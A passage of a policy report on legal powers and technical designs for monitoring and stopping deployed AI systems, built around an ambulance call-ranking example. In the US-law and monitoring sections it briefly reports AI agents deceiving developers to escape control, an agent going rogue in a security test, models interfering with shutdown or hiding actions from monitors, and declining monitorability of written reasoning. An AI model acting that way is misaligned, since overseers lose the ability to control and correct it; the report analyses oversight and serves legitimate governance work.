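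Article 20 requires providers to intervene if they consider, or have reason to consider, that their high-risk system does not conform to the Act. They must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. They must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

A provider must correct a system that may not comply with the Act, while a deployer must suspend one that may present a risk. If a system is dangerous but compliant, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authority, but Article 20 does not clearly require the provider to disable anything. Both duties will often apply to the same system, because the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently. A ranking system that starts to overlook heart attacks, for example, would have trouble meeting that standard.

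The duty to correct can also fall on a company that cannot carry it out. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider, and the original provider loses that role. Suppose the ambulance service substantially modifies the ranking while the software company continues to host it. The service then has to correct or disable the system, although the software company controls the servers.

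The original provider must help the new one, which under the 2026 amendment includes disclosing known failure modes and giving targeted access for testing. But the Act directs this help mainly at the assessment a system undergoes before sale, as Perez observes of the original text. The ambulance service would be wise to secure a contractual right to have the system stopped.

### What the authorities can order

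Each EU country has *market surveillance authorities*, public bodies that enforce product rules. The Act gives them several powers over AI systems.

- **Article 79**: if a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, the authority must order the company responsible to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days. If it does too little, the authority must impose restrictions itself.
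- **Article 80**: the authority can re-examine a system whose provider classified it as not high-risk.
- **Article 81**: if one country's measures against a non-compliant system turn out to be justified, the other countries must also restrict it.
- **Article 82**: if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority must require measures that remove the risk.
- **Article 83**: if formal faults such as missing documentation persist, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales, or ensure a withdrawal or recall.

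Authorities can order a *withdrawal*, which prevents further supply of a system, or a *recall*, which can also mean taking a system out of service or disabling its use. Perez classifies the authorities' powers as powers over a system's presence on the market, while acknowledging that the definition of recall carries them further. An authority can therefore have a running system disabled, but only by ordering a company to do it. It has no right to use the stop function that Article 14 requires.

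The Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can serve as the basis for many different systems. Under Article 93(1)(c), it can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the model runs in the provider's cloud, ending access to it should also cut off the systems built on it. Copies that customers have downloaded could keep running, and the Act defines recall only for AI systems, so it's unclear what recalling a model would involve.

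Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they themselves judge its large-scale risks unacceptable.

The 2026 amendment expands the role of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office is now the only supervisor for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions including critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. It can demand access to a system, make a company preserve data, and order a withdrawal or recall. It can enforce its decisions with penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

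National authorities still supervise other companies that use such a system. If they suspect the provider of a breach, they can ask the AI Office to assess it. The office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and the system may still be running during that time.

The following table shows who can act on a running system under the Act.

| Party | What prompts action | Effect on the running system |
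|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Their own judgement | Can interrupt it directly |
| Deployer | Reason to think it presents a risk | Must suspend its own use |
| Provider | Reason to think it breaks the Act | Must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it |
| National authority | Its own finding of a risk or breach | Can order a company to disable it through a recall |
| Commission | Concerns about a general-purpose model | Can cut off supply of the model beneath it |

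### The faulty ranking in 2028

Suppose the faulty update from the earlier example arrives on a Monday in 2028, when the high-risk duties apply to the ranking system. The updated system ranks ten chest-pain calls a day too low, and the ambulance service's monitor raises the alarm on Tuesday evening.

The *ambulance service* now has reason to think that the ranking presents a risk, so it must inform the software company and the authority and suspend the system. Article 26(5) refers to suspending "the use of that system", so the service would take a legal risk by stopping only part of it, even if a doctor might prefer to hand only the chest-pain calls to a nurse and keep the ranking for other calls.

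The *shift supervisor* can stop the ranking at once. The service had to give the supervisor the authority and training to do so, but the Act puts no personal duty on the supervisor. Any such duty would come from an employment contract or national law.

The *software company* must decide whether the ranking still meets the Act's accuracy requirement. If it has reason to think the ranking does not, it must act immediately and, where applicable, inform the other ambulance services that use it. Restoring the version from before Monday may be the best correction, since dispatchers would have to sort calls by hand only briefly.

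The *cloud company* has no duty of its own to stop anything. If its services form part of the ranking system, Article 25(4) requires it and the software company to agree in writing on the information, access and assistance that the software company needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't cover what each must do for the other when the system has to stop, so they would have to add those terms themselves.

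The *authority* matters most if the two companies do nothing. Once it has evaluated the system and found a breach, it can allow up to 15 working days (three weeks) for a correction. The fault would affect another 210 chest-pain calls in that time. The authority can set a shorter deadline, and should in a case like this. The *Commission* would become involved only if the ranking ran on a general-purpose model, or if the AI Office supervised the system.

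The law gives the *caller* some protections, but none of them gets an ambulance there sooner. The caller has a right to know that the service uses a high-risk system on them. They may be able to obtain an explanation afterwards, and they can complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account.

These duties require the parties to share information, but Perez notes that none requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. If the supervisor suspends the ranking on the dispatchers' screens while another program continues to use its output, each party could believe that another had dealt with the problem.

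### Korea, Vietnam and China

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown of a running system if it is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". This power dates from 2020 and comes from Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The request can go to the developer, the service provider or a user of the technology, who must comply unless they have good cause not to.

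The same article allows the science minister only to recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function. An agency could therefore request a shutdown from a company that has no quick way to perform one. Perez also doubts the power would work in an emergency, because it belongs to the whole central government, with no dedicated institution to support it. If the ambulance ranking failed in Seoul, the health ministry and the science ministry could each wait for the other to act.

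Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, did not fix this. It requires companies to manage risks, respond to safety accidents and assign human oversight to high-impact systems. The minister can order a company to end a violation only after an investigation. The Act refers to the older shutdown power only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, assigns the roles more clearly. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to repair, temporarily suspend or recall the system and to notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. The authority can require suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary", even if the company has not failed in its duties.

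The two laws differ on when to act and who must do it. Vietnam's Article 12 applies once an incident has occurred, so a near miss may not be enough, whereas the EU deployer has to act on a risk. Vietnam also places the duty to suspend on the developer and provider, who can stop the system for every customer. Under the EU law, a single ambulance service can suspend its own use faster, but this protects only its own callers at first.

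Vietnam's law gives systems already in use when it took effect 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority can have a system suspended if it determines that the system risks causing serious harm. The EU's transition provisions give older systems a long time to comply but include no equivalent safeguard.

China's rules focus on services and the information they produce. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. Regulators can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious.

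The 2026 measures on human-like AI services, in force since July, go somewhat further. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service, and must store the relevant records. It must also plan how to end a service securely and notify users before doing so. Regulators can suspend new registrations or related services, and can close the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem. These rules address some of the consequences of stopping a service, which few other laws do. However, they cover services such as companion chatbots, and a system that ranks emergency calls would probably fall under neither set of measures.

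### The United States

No American law dedicated to AI gives officials the power to stop a running system. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework in which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models before wider release. The section that sets up the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. When the government forced Anthropic's models offline that month, it relied on export controls. A voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

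State laws mostly require companies to provide information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. Neither law gives the office that receives the reports the power to interrupt the model. Laws in twelve states require operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires operators to end the conversation.

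California's AI Transparency Act contains the closest thing to a duty to stop a system, and the purpose of that duty is to keep AI-generated content labelled. If a customer modifies a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering this. That customer must then stop using the system, but it continues to run for everyone else.

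Three proposals would have gone further, but none has become law. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, the model and any derivatives under their control. They would also have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

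California's PAUSE Act, introduced in 2026 but not enacted, would have required a chatbot to stop responding after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The moderator would have worked for the operator, so the decision would have stayed inside the company.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. The bill would apply to companies that offer others access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The ambulance service's supplier would be far too small to qualify, but a company whose model underlies the ranking might.

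Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular users or patterns of use, and shut the system down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance, for example by inspecting the site, which is a step the EU chain lacks.

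Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

Under the bill's text, the Secretary can give an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. Some covered incidents require no actual harm, such as a model interfering with a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. But a model that is capable of catastrophe and has done nothing unusual would be outside the emergency power. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), describes the power more broadly, as one to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

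The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that lawmakers proposed the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had gone rogue in a security test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers this incident because it happened during a test, while the government could reply that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet. The draft is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why it does not settle the point.

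An order could also harm people who depend on the model. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, and could require companies to be able to switch users to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not explicitly require the same consideration for emergency orders, although they must be proportionate to the incident. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

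Perez wrote in early October that the bill had gone to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection and that Moran was its only cosponsor. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

### A survey of forty instruments

Most of these laws appear in Perez's survey of forty instruments whose core task is to govern AI systems or services. The forty include international principles, technical standards and company policies as well as laws. Perez recorded whether each one empowers an authority to order a stop, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires the ability to stop to be built into the system.

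Seven instruments contain a binding requirement of at least one of these kinds: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, China's 2023 and 2026 measures, Korea's two framework acts and Vietnam's law. Only the requirements in the EU AI Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law apply to an AI system in operation. The others apply to a service or to a customer's right to use a system.

The figure of seven out of forty slightly understates how much the law contains. Thirteen of the forty entries are state chatbot statutes, which all address much the same problem. Counting them as one entry would make the figure seven out of 28, or a quarter. Other entries, such as the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, could not have contained a binding legal rule. Those three policies mainly concern whether to develop or release a model, and include few provisions for stopping one already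 in use.

The survey also leaves out laws that regulate an older activity in which people now use AI. Texas, for example, requires the responsible state department to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operational condition. This could take a dangerous AI system off the road, but the survey does not count it because it is in a vehicle code. For the same reason, the survey excludes rules on medical devices and financial trading, and the suspension powers in Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Perez also omits measures that suspend a single user and laws that only prohibit certain outputs. His result is good evidence that AI-specific laws rarely provide for stopping a system, but an official facing a dangerous system should also check the laws of its sector.

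The survey's more useful contribution is a set of four questions to ask of any law on stopping.

Perez identifies six places where people can halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Stopping the model does not cancel instructions the agent has already sent. No law in force specifically covers the servers, processors or power supply, and none provides for action at several places at once.

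EU law names several parties that may stop an AI system, and Korean law allows any central agency to request a stop. In both cases, the public authority depends on a company to carry out the stop, and nobody is responsible for coordinating the companies if there are several.

Perez finds only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the regulated company: imminent harm in Korea, and the authority's own finding of serious risk during Vietnam's transition period. This seems too strict, because he classifies Article 82 of the EU AI Act as a breach-based trigger even though it applies to systems that comply with the Act and the authority makes the finding of risk. The more serious practical problem is that the authority will often need the provider's data to make that finding.

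Under nearly all of the instruments, the regulated company's knowledge is what counts. Deployers often notice harm first, but they usually cannot inspect the model, so they depend on the provider to explain it. Airlines also depend on manufacturers, but they have their own engineers, and independent investigators examine accidents. Members of the public have even less influence than deployers. Anyone who sees a person trapped on an escalator may press the stop button, but a caller whose father has waited forty minutes with chest pain can only report the delay and hope the report reaches someone with the power to act.

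## Designing the monitoring and setting the point at which it calls for action

Most AI laws leave companies to decide what to measure in a running system and how bad a result must be before somebody acts. The ambulance service has to settle both before its dispatchers start using the ranking. Johnson and colleagues write the first as the attribute $P$ to look for and the second as the trigger condition $tc$ to apply to each judgement.

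There is little established practice to copy when designing monitoring for deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said that they lacked trusted standards, that it was often unclear what to measure, and that they had no clear plan for responding to an anomaly. Workshop comments cannot show how common each problem is, but the last is serious wherever it occurs, because an alarm with no planned response may be logged without anyone acting on it.

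### Logs

Every other kind of monitoring depends on a record of what the system did. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's post-market monitoring, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. For the ambulance ranking, this duty starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

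*Article 12* specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, recommends logging each output with its context, watching for drift (a gradual change in the data or in performance), and keeping identifiers that link each model to the data and training run that produced it.

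For each call, the ambulance service would want to record the input, the ranking, the time, any change a dispatcher made and, later, what the crew found. It would also want to record the model's version and settings, which Johnson and colleagues include in every record as the characteristics $\chi$. Without them, nobody could tell whether a rise in errors began with Monday's update.

A log of rankings does not show which rankings were wrong, and it may omit what people did about them. If a dispatcher notices a doubtful ranking but leaves it alone because she thinks the supervisor is handling it, a technical log would show nothing unusual. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures arise from this kind of confusion over roles, delegation and oversight, and that logs limited to inputs, outputs, tool use and errors therefore fall short of Article 12.

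That reading of the law is debatable, because the legislators required the identity of human verifiers only for biometric systems when they could have required it for every system. The argument is stronger as engineering advice. If the people running a service cannot reconstruct who knew about a fault, they will struggle to fix the handover that let it continue.

### Checks on single calls

An input check compares each case with the conditions the provider designed the system for. If the software company built the ranking for adults speaking the local language, the check could flag a child's voice, an unfamiliar language or a line too poor to transcribe. It gives the earliest warning available because it does not depend on the patient's outcome. However, it misses ordinary calls that the system ranks badly and flags many unusual calls that the system handles well. It also depends on a precise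 statement of intended use. If the provider writes only "emergency calls" in the instructions, almost nothing falls outside the intended use.

Checks on outputs look for rankings that seem wrong in themselves. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) designed one that tests whether a system treats similar people similarly. It compares each real case, $i_a$, with invented cases, $i_s$, and calculates a score:

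$$F(i_a, i_s) = f\big(d_{\text{in}}(i_a, i_s)\big) - d_{\text{out}}\big(S(i_a), S(i_s)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the system, $d_{\text{in}}$ measures how far apart two inputs are, and $d_{\text{out}}$ measures how far apart the system's outputs are. The function $f$ sets the largest difference in output that a given difference in input can justify. A negative score means the system has exceeded this limit.

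Suppose the system ranks calls on five levels, with level 1 the most urgent, and puts a call from a 58-year-old man with "tightness" in his chest at level 4. The monitor generates a call that is identical except that the man says "pressure", and the system puts it at level 1. If $f$ allows calls this similar to differ by one level, the score is $1 - 3 = -2$. The overseer receives the score and the generated call, so she can see what changed the result.

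To find such a call, the monitor randomly alters an invented case. It keeps every change that lowers the score and occasionally keeps one that raises it, so that the search does not get stuck. When time runs out, it returns the lowest score found. The emissions experiment described below allowed up to 3,000 attempts. With a new emergency call every 86 seconds, that many attempts per call would mean about 35 extra rankings a second. The rate would have to be higher in practice, because the dispatcher needs the answer much sooner than 86 seconds.

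Biewer and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented university that scores 4,096 applicants for a doctoral programme. The monitor flags three of them. Alexa faces rejection, although an otherwise identical applicant from the university ranked just below hers would have gone through. John's record does not support his average score. Eugene's top score also looks too high, but he would have passed anyway. The overseer learns from a flag that the system treated two similar cases very differently, but she still has to work out which one it got wrong.

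The researchers also applied this kind of search to nitrogen oxide emissions, using data recorded from two diesel Audis. Some carmakers had evaded emission limits by programming cars to recognise the single official test, so the search looked for driving patterns close to that test that produced very different emissions. For a car approved in 2020, it found a pattern within 15 km/h of the official one on which predicted emissions were 96 milligrams per kilometre higher, exceeding the researchers' tolerance of 88. For the 2021 model, they found no violation. They had not yet driven either pattern with a real car, so the first result would justify testing the car on the road but not accusing its maker of cheating.

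Any violation the monitor reports is real under the chosen definition of similarity, but the monitor can miss others, so Biewer and colleagues warn designers not to present the absence of a counterexample as proof of fairness. Johnson and colleagues mention a similar limit on tests that compare streams of data. A program that finds a moment at which two endless streams differ has shown that they differ, but no program can show in this way that they never will.

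For the ambulance service, the bigger gap is that the monitor can miss consistent errors. If Monday's update ranks every chest-pain call too low, near-identical calls all receive the same wrong ranking and the monitor may find nothing. The method, as Biewer and colleagues define it, also assumes that the same input always produces the same output, which is often untrue of systems built on language models. They argue that the law would oblige overseers to use a tool of this kind if nothing else could make their oversight effective. However, they based this on a draft of the AI Act, and they demonstrate their fairness monitor only on a toy example, without claiming that it is ready for real use. Their argument gives providers a reason to develop better tools, but it does little to show that anyone must install this one.

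### Patterns, actions and complaints

Statistics over many calls can reveal a consistent error that isn't visible in any single ranking. The service could track how often crews find a heart attack after a low ranking, and compare the rate across districts, age groups and versions of the model. Biewer and colleagues suggest logging individual fairness scores for the same purpose, because one group may turn out to be flagged far more often than another.

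Averages can also hide a fault. If the number of dangerous misrankings rises from 10 to 20 in 1,000 calls, the share of calls without one falls only from 99% to 98%. The change would be hard to see on a chart of overall accuracy, but it might be obvious on a chart of chest-pain calls alone. Even a chart that reveals the fault comes too late to help the patients whose calls supplied the data.

The ranking system only produces a list. If the service later bought an agent that could redirect crews, it would also need a record of each instruction the agent sent, the tool it used, and whether the agent had permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that such monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies nobody approved, and can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill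 and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

Before today's agents existed, Etzioni and Etzioni proposed in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* that "AI guardians" monitor other AI systems and correct them. They thought a guardian could be simpler than the system it watched, as a circuit breaker is simpler than the wiring of a house. A simple guardian works for enforcing a fixed limit, such as never leaving a district without a crew, but works less well for judging whether an unusual instruction was sensible. Records of actions also contain little about harmful inaction, because an agent that fails to send a crew produces no instruction to review.

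Reports from crews, dispatchers and callers can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. They are also the least complete source, because callers do not know how the system ranked their calls and patients who die cannot complain. One participant in the workshops of Rao and colleagues remarked that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic failures over frequent ones. The ambulance service can make reports more useful by giving crews a quick way to mark a call as wrongly ranked, with the call number attached so that staff can find it in the log.

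### Hits, misses and false alarms

The service has to define an error before it can count errors. Johnson and colleagues require that a monitor be able to compute the attribute it looks for, and a monitor can't compute "ranks chest pain too low" until someone specifies how low is too low. The service might call a ranking dangerous if a nurse reviewing the call would have ranked it at least two levels higher. It also needs a separate category for calls with missing data, which would otherwise be counted as correct.

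Signal detection theory, which describes how well people and instruments distinguish a signal from noise, sorts the results of any check into four groups. A *hit* is a real problem that the check flags, and a *miss* is one it doesn't flag. A *false alarm* is a flag on a case with no problem, and a *correct rejection* is a case with no problem that the check doesn't flag. The check's *sensitivity* is the share of real problems it flags.

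Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000 calls are dangerously misranked. The service has a check with 90% sensitivity that also flags 5% of the acceptable rankings. On an average day it would produce these results:

| | Dangerously misranked | Acceptably ranked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 hits | 49.5 false alarms | 58.5 |
| Not flagged | 1 miss | 940.5 correct rejections | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

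The check flags about 59 calls, and only 9 of them, or 15%, are dangerously misranked. The check is good, but acceptable rankings outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. The proportion of real problems among all cases, here 1%, is called the *base rate*.

If the software company improved the ranking until only one call a day was dangerous, the same check would flag about 51 calls a day, of which an average of 0.9 would be real errors. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers might reasonably start to ignore them, even though neither the check nor the reviewers had become any worse.

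Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a check is worth having. This one classifies about 95% of calls correctly, but a check that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly and miss every dangerous ranking. A drafter setting a minimum standard should therefore specify the sensitivity and the false alarm rate separately, and state the assumed base rate.

The service also has to check whether the monitor's sensitivity is really 90%. Reviewing flagged calls doesn't reveal missed errors, so the service needs to review a random sample of unflagged calls too. A nurse who reviews 50 of these a day should find a missed error about once every 19 days if sensitivity is 90%, and about once every four days if it has fallen to 50%. The service would need weeks of reviews to establish the difference. Crews' findings on arrival provide a larger but less reliable sample.

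### When to act on a single call

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they cause harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study data from many cases and may retrain or redesign the system. The two need different triggers, because one flagged output may deserve a second look without casting doubt on the whole system.

For one call, let $p$ be the probability that the ranking is dangerously wrong. Let $C$ be the cost of a needless intervention, including any delay it causes to other patients. Let $L$ be the loss that a justified intervention avoids, after subtracting what the intervention itself costs. If the service intervenes, it wastes $C$ with probability $1-p$. If it does nothing, it suffers the avoidable loss $L$ with probability $p$. Intervening is better when

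$$pL > (1-p)C,$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Suppose the intervention is a five-minute review by a nurse, and missing a dangerous ranking is 50 times as bad as wasting one review. The nurse should then review a call if the chance that its ranking is dangerous exceeds $1/(1+50)$, or about 2%. That chance is 15% for flagged calls and about 0.1% for unflagged ones, so she should review every flagged call, and unflagged calls only when they are in the random sample. Reviewing every flagged call would take almost five hours of nursing time a day.

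Sending a crew immediately has a higher threshold, because it may take the crew away from somebody else. If a justified dispatch prevents only four times as much harm as a needless one causes, the threshold is $1/(1+4)$, or 20%. The flag alone would then not justify sending a crew, but a nurse's confirmation normally would. The service can use the same check for both decisions as long as each has its own response.

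The ratio of 50 is invented, and any real figure would be open to dispute. But reviewing the flagged calls is worthwhile whenever $L$ is more than 5.5 times $C$, since there are 49.5 false alarms for every 9 hits. A ratio of 20 or 100 would therefore lead to the same conclusion.

The rule also helps to decide how sensitive the check should be. The service should apply it to the flags that each increase in sensitivity adds, not to all the flags combined. Suppose the software company offers a setting that catches 99% of dangerous rankings but flags 15% of acceptable ones. It would catch 0.9 more errors a day and produce 99 more false alarms. About 6% of all flags would be correct, which is still above the 2% threshold. But only 0.9% of the *additional* flags would be correct, so reviewing them would cost more than it saved.

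Choosing $C$ and $L$ is partly a moral decision, because the ambulance service pays for the reviews while the patient bears most of the loss from a missed error. A service that wanted fewer reviews could set $C$ high. The service should therefore record both values and the reasons for them before the system goes live, when no particular patient's case is influencing the choice.

False alarms can injure people as well as waste time. Etzioni and Etzioni mention complaints about automatic emergency brakes that stopped cars for no reason, endangering the traffic around them. The cost $C$ of an automatic intervention has to include such harm.

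### When to act on the whole system

Biewer and colleagues advise taking a system out of use if its monitor finds many problem cases, until someone understands why. They do not specify how many cases should trigger this, but a statistical model can help set the number.

Suppose that on a normal day the nurses confirm nine of the flagged calls as dangerous, and the service sets an alarm for any day with 18 or more. How often would it go off by chance? If errors occur independently and at a steady average rate $\lambda$, their daily number $X$ follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of reaching 18 is

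$$P(X \ge 18) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{17} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

With $\lambda = 9$, this is 0.53%, or about two false alarms a year. If Monday's faulty update adds ten dangerous misrankings a day, doubling the total to 20, the check should catch 18 of the 20, and the alarm has a 53% chance of going off.

The service therefore has about an even chance of detecting the fault on Monday evening. The chance rises to 78% by Tuesday evening and 90% by Wednesday evening. The family of the patient who died on Thursday would need a figure like this to show that a proper monitor would have sounded the alarm in time.

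A lower alarm level finds the fault sooner but goes off more often for no reason:

| Alarm at | Normal days with an alarm | False alarms a year | Days with an alarm after errors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 confirmed errors | 4.1% | 15 | 79% |
| 18 confirmed errors | 0.5% | 2 | 53% |
| 20 confirmed errors | 0.1% | 0.4 | 35% |

Counting flags without human confirmation works badly, because most flags are mistaken and their number hardly changes when the ranking gets worse. If dangerous errors double, the average rises only from 58.5 flags a day to 67. An alarm set at 80 flags would have about the same false alarm rate as one set at 18 confirmed errors, but it would detect the doubling on only about 7% of days.

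Slow deterioration is easier to detect when errors are counted over a longer period. If the average rose by a third, from 9 confirmed errors a day to 12, the daily alarm at 18 would go off on about 6% of days. A weekly alarm at 85 errors would go off in 47% of weeks after the same rise, and in about one week in 200 if the average had stayed at 9 a day. The service could run both alarms, using the daily one for sudden faults and the weekly one for gradual decline.

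#### What an alarm is evidence of

An alarm does not prove that the system has a fault. How likely a fault is depends on how common faults are, just as it does for a single call. If the ranking has a fault that doubles its errors on one day in 100, the probability of a fault on a day when the alarm sounds is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.531}{0.01 \times 0.531 + 0.99 \times 0.0053} \approx 0.50.$$

The rule for single calls applies here too, with $C$ as the harm of switching to manual sorting when there is no fault and $L$ as the harm avoided by switching during a real one. At even odds, the service should switch if $L$ is greater than $C$. If manual sorting is slow and dangerous, $C$ may be greater, in which case the service should investigate first. A second alarm the next day would raise the probability of a lasting fault to about 99%, but waiting for it would mean another day of misranked calls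 if the fault is real. Under the EU AI Act, the deployer's duty to suspend begins when it has "reason to consider" that there is a risk, but the Act does not express this threshold as a probability.

Some events should trigger action the first time they happen. If a nurse finds that the system has ranked a patient who is in cardiac arrest last in the queue, nobody should wait for 17 more cases before looking for the cause.

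#### Where the figures could go wrong

All these figures assume that nurses review every flag on the same day and judge it correctly. If staff shortages halve the number of reviews, the normal count falls to 4.5. If errors then double, the count only returns to 9, and the alarm almost never sounds. The service should therefore adjust the alarm to the number of reviews completed. It should also treat an unusually quiet day as a warning. If the check normally flags 59 calls and one day flags 20, the check has probably broken down.

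The model also assumes a steady average and independent errors. In practice, call volume rises and falls. On a winter day when the normal average is 13, the alarm at 18 would go off about 11% of the time with nothing wrong, so the service needs different alarm levels for busy and quiet periods. Some errors also share a cause, such as a fault on one telephone line, and the resulting clusters make extreme days more common than the Poisson model predicts. The service should test the alarm on several months of its own records before relying on the 0.5% figure.

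Finally, the calculation is valid only if the check catches the new errors as well as it caught the old ones. If the update produces a kind of misranking that the check does not detect, the confirmed count stays at nine while patients wait. The random sample of unflagged calls and crew reports are the main protection against this.

### What monitoring cannot observe

A nurse's review is quick, but it is an opinion about how urgent the call was. The diagnosis that would confirm or correct it may come from a hospital days later. If the service waited three days for each diagnosis, the faulty update would affect another 30 calls before the first day's results were complete. The service could sensibly base the alarm on the nurses' judgements and use the diagnoses afterwards to check how reliable the nurses are.

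For some calls, the ambulance service never reliably learns whether the system's ranking was right. A caller who gives up waiting and takes a taxi may not appear in its records again. Successful interventions also distort the data. When a nurse moves a heart attack patient up the queue and he survives, his recovery must not count as evidence that the original ranking was harmless, so the log has to record the system's ranking separately from the final one.

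Privacy limits what the parties can collect and share, in addition to the laws that restrict general monitoring of users. Emergency calls contain health data, names and addresses. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers can also prevent sharing. Removing names may not be enough, because times and details can still identify someone. The software company could instead receive daily counts by call type and model version, while the recordings stay with the ambulance service. That protects callers reasonably well, but a fault affecting a rare combination of symptoms could go unnoticed in the totals.

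Lack of access to the model and its training data also hinders deployers. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams succeeded largely by studying samples of its training data, and the one team without such samples failed. An ambulance service is normally in the same position as that team, so it has to rely on what it can observe from outside.

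Monitoring an agent has often included reading the reasoning it writes down as it works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, including how much their written reasoning reveals. A trigger that depends on an agent writing down a dangerous plan could therefore stop working after an update without anyone noticing. An ambulance service that uses an agent to redirect ambulances should base its main triggers on the instructions the agent sends and where the crews end up.

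## Designing the means to intervene, stop and restart a system

An alarm about the ranking helps patients only if the ambulance service can respond to it safely. If the only control is an off switch, the supervisor may hesitate to use it over a handful of bad rankings. The service therefore needs to prepare several responses of different strengths before the system goes live.

### The range of interventions

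| Intervention | In the example | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation | A dispatcher must approve any low ranking for chest pain | Catches a mistake before it has any effect | Takes time, and people may approve without reading |
| Withhold an output | The software hides a doubtful ranking and sends the call to a nurse | All other calls carry on as normal | Misses errors that the check cannot recognise |
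| Remove a permission | An agent may suggest moving crews but can no longer send them | Works whatever the agent produces | Somebody must take over the blocked task |
| Fall back to a simpler system | Dispatchers use last month's version or a fixed list of questions | Keeps the service running | The simpler system has faults of its own |
| Suspend use | Dispatchers sort every call by hand | Protects callers when nobody knows how far the fault extends | Needs trained staff at once |
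| Shut down fully | The software company switches the model off for all customers | Protects services that have not noticed the fault | Every customer needs a fallback at the same moment |
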